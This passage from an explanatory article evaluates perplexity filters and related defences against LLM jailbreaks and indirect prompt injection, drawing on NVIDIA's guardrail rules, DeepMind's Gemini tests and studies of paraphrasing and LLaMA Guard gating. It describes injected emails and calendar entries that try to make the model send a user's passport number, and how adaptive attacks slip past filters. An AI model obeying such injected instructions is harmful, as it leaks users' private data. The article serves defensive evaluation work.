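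Only the jailbreaks that the prefix and suffix rule targets typically have higher perplexity, although NVIDIA says this of jailbreak attempts in general. A prompt with a perplexity of only 20 triggers the length rule at a length of about 1,800. If the program counts characters, that is roughly 300 words, so a harmless article pasted into the chat could trigger the rule.

At the error rates NVIDIA reports, a service that blocked every prompt triggering either rule would reject about 7.5% of harmless prompts, nearly all because of the length rule. An operator who only wants to detect GCG strings can set the length threshold so high that no prompt reaches it.

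Another reference page, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, says the program computes "sliding window perplexity". This probably means the method Hugging Face describes, in which the window determines how much text the model processes at once. If so, the program doesn't search for the least likely stretch of text, and NVIDIA's thresholds would be unsuitable for a minimum window score.

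### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, published in May 2025, reports the results of using a perplexity filter against these attacks. In the first set of tests, a user asked Gemini to summarize an email that contained instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved email.

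Three automated attacks produced the instructions. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens to a readable instruction. Actor-Critic and TAP use language models to write and revise instructions in ordinary language. The researchers set the threshold using harmless emails, and the filter detected these shares of the Beam Search attacks on early versions of Gemini 1.5:

| Model | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
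|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, attacks developed on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter detected none of the Actor-Critic or TAP attacks on either Gemini model. This is expected for readable text, given the overlap argument.

Of the window sizes tested, 20 tokens gave the best balance of detection and false alarms. With that window, the filter detected 81% of attacks with no false positives, and 90.5% at false positive rates of both 0.5% and 1%. The paper doesn't report results for the other window sizes.

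These percentages probably come from very few attacks. The exact figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 68.75%, which is 11 out of 16, and the two figures for 20-token windows match 17 and 19 out of 21. The study doesn't give the counts, but each attack produced fewer than 20 strings in its later tests on an undefended Gemini 2.0. If these counts are right, the improvement from 81% to 90.5% comes from two attacks. With 11 detections out of 16, the true detection rate could be between about 41% and 89%.

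The false positive rates are also uncertain. The study's general test for false positives used 1,000 spam emails, each paired with ten user requests. Because the filter scores only the email, the ten requests add little information. Spam may also differ from the emails people want summarized. The researchers expect more false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are common in work email.

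The refusal rule in the study's appendix has the wrong sign on the log-likelihood, so anyone copying it should use surprisal (the negative log-likelihood) instead.

### High attack success on Gemini 2.0

The same defence looks much weaker in the study's tests on Gemini 2.0. There the attacker hid the instructions in a calendar entry, again to obtain a passport number, and the researchers set the filter's false positive rate to 1% on harmless text. The best string from each attack succeeded at these rates:

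| Attack | No defence | Filter, attack not adapted to it | Filter, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The filter detected Beam Search fairly well on Gemini 1.5, but on Gemini 2.0 the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time without adapting to the filter. This is mainly because the Gemini 1.5 test measured the share of all attack strings that the filter detected, while the Gemini 2.0 test measured how often the single most successful string worked with the filter in place.

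A filter can detect most strings and still allow a high peak success rate. Suppose it detects each of 16 strings with 75% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it detects all of them is $0.75^{16}$, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, at least one string passes, and if that string works on the model, the peak success rate is high.

The peak is the right measure for an attacker who can find a string that passes and then use it on many people. The average detection rate is more relevant to attackers who send strings without knowing which will work. The tests also differ in the model, the task and the attack strings, so the change of measure may not explain the whole difference. The researchers found that defence results on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on Gemini 2.0, and they recommend repeating the evaluation for every new model.

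Beam Search and TAP succeeded less often when they were adapted to the filter. The researchers suspect that the defence gave the search programs a poor signal to follow. This offers an operator little reassurance, because an attacker who knows about the filter can still use the strings from the ordinary search. If we count the higher of the ordinary and adapted results for each attack, the filter made a substantial difference only to Actor-Critic, whose peak fell from 96.8% to 75%.

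By the time the study appeared, Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. Without any external defence, Beam Search no longer succeeded at all in the calendar test, but TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time. A perplexity filter would add little protection there, because it is best at detecting Beam Search, which had already stopped working.

### What to do after a flag

Jain and colleagues reject the simplest response, refusing every flagged prompt, because of the false alarms. They suggest applying another defence to flagged prompts, or using the flags in a wider effort to identify malicious users.

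One such defence is to have a second language model paraphrase the prompt before the chat model reads it. The paraphrase should preserve an ordinary request but lose the exact tokens that make a suffix work. Jain and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT as the paraphraser. They also tested retokenization, which keeps the text but splits it into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The success rates of GCG attacks were:

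| Prompt | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| Request without a suffix | 5% | 31% |
| Request with a suffix | 79% | 96% |
| With a suffix, paraphrased | 5% | 33% |
| With a suffix, retokenized | 52% | 52% |

Paraphrasing almost completely removed the suffix's effect. It helped much less on a third model, Alpaca, where the attack's success rate fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix.

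Paraphrasing also made answers to harmless prompts worse, lowering AlpacaEval scores by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues therefore consider it most realistic to paraphrase only prompts that a detector has flagged. If the filter flags 8.9% of harmless prompts and each of those answers loses 10% in quality, the average loss over all harmless prompts is about 0.9%.

That estimate may be too low, because harmless prompts that trigger the filter often contain code, order numbers or web addresses, which a paraphrase can easily damage. Jain and colleagues also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which is too short for many long prompts. The user also waits longer, because the chat model can't start until the paraphrase is ready.

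Retokenization needs no second model, but it protected Vicuna and Guanaco less well and did not help Falcon. It also lowered AlpacaEval scores, from 54.4% to 47.6% on Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% on Guanaco.

Paraphrasing is less useful against readable attacks, since a good paraphrase keeps their meaning. In the Gemini 2.0 tests, attackers who adapted to paraphrasing succeeded 4.8% of the time with Beam Search but 95.2% with TAP. A perplexity filter also misses readable attacks, so combining it with paraphrasing still leaves them unblocked.

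A safety classifier can check whether the request in a flagged prompt is harmful, so it could clear a harmless message that contains an order number and block a harmful request that contains an adversarial suffix. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a classifier trained to detect jailbreaks, works with the same library as NVIDIA's perplexity rules.

Suspicious text can manipulate a classifier that reads it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also tested a classifier that checks whether the model's proposed response is plausible given the user's request, without access to the retrieved text. If the user asked for a summary and the model tries to send an email, the classifier can flag the email without processing the text that prompted it. Even after adapting to this defence, the best attack succeeded only 3% of the time. However, the researchers did not measure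 how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions, and it may miss an attack that resembles the user's own request.

Logging flags by account does not affect harmless users at first, and repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single one. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless prompts has a 63% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.3% chance of five or more, if false alarms are independent. An attacker who tests random-looking strings against the live service could trigger far more flags. When Beam Search adapted to the filter on Gemini 2.0, it needed about 50,000 queries to find its best string. An attacker who runs the search on an open model elsewhere might send only the finished string, so the account logs would contain very little evidence.

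However, false alarms are not independent, because people tend to write the same kind of text repeatedly. The bigram filter of Boreiko and colleagues rejected about seven in ten Finnish requests, so a rule based on repeated flags would treat a user who writes in Finnish as an attacker. The operator should therefore review the flagged text before taking action against an account. If the text came from a retrieved email, the operator should investigate the sender rather than the user who asked for a summary.

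### Using the filter as a gate

A service can score every prompt with the filter and send only the suspicious ones to a safety classifier. The service blocks a prompt only if the classifier also flags it as unsafe.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this arrangement with LLaMA Guard on 17,297 prompts. Of these, 724 were attacks with optimized suffixes and 16,573 were harmless. They compared their running sum, which detects a lasting rise in entropy, with perplexity filters:

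| Classifier | Gate | Calls saved | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 | none | 0% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | whole-prompt perplexity | less than 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | five-token windows | 18.2% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | running sum | 42.2% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | none | 0% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | whole-prompt perplexity | 0.2% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
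| LLaMA Guard 2 | ten-token windows | 13.5% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | running sum | 33.8% | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The running sum saved more than twice as many calls as the best windowed filter at a similar F1. At 0.55 seconds per call, checking every prompt with LLaMA Guard 1 takes about 2.6 hours, and the running sum cuts that by 67 minutes.

These savings depend on how Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold. For each gate, they chose the threshold that saved the most calls while F1 still rounded to its highest value at two decimal places. At the threshold with the highest unrounded F1, the running sum saved only 22.3% of calls to LLaMA Guard 1 and 16.7% of calls to LLaMA Guard 2.

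F1 can also stay nearly the same when the system misses more attacks. With LLaMA Guard 1, the running sum lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.82, so the system missed about 20 more of the 724 attacks. It also raised precision from 0.77 to 0.81, which means roughly 45 fewer false alarms, so F1 barely changed. An operator who considers a missed attack much worse than a false alarm might not accept that tradeoff.

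The comparison is hard for perplexity filters because Alshaalan and Rodrigues sampled the harmless prompts to match three times the attacks' perplexity. On more ordinary traffic, a windowed filter might save a larger share of the calls. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set attacks at 4.2% of the prompts to resemble the rate of toxic and unsafe messages in real chat logs. Optimized suffixes are probably much rarer than that.

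The test also contained no natural-language jailbreaks, which are the attacks that a gate is most likely to lose. LLaMA Guard may be able to recognize a harmful role-play prompt from its meaning, but it never sees the prompt if the gate doesn't forward it. If the gate forwards a share $g$ of these jailbreaks and the classifier catches a share $r$ of those it receives, the system catches

$$g\times r$$

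With LLaMA Guard 1, the running sum forwarded about 56% of the harmless prompts. If it did no better than chance on natural-language jailbreaks, it would forward about 56% of those too. A classifier that catches 85% of these jailbreaks on its own would then catch only about 48% if it saw only the forwarded prompts. A stricter filter would save more classifier calls but miss more jailbreaks. If it forwarded only 1% of harmless prompts and 1% of these jailbreaks, the combined system would catch less than 1% of the jailbreaks.

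A service can avoid this loss by sending every prompt to the classifier and blocking those that either detector flags. The filter can then catch suffixes that the classifier misses. However, this saves no classifier calls, and the system raises a false alarm whenever either detector does. A service that can't run the classifier on every prompt can send it a random sample of the prompts the gate would have let through, and use the results to estimate how many attacks the gate misses.
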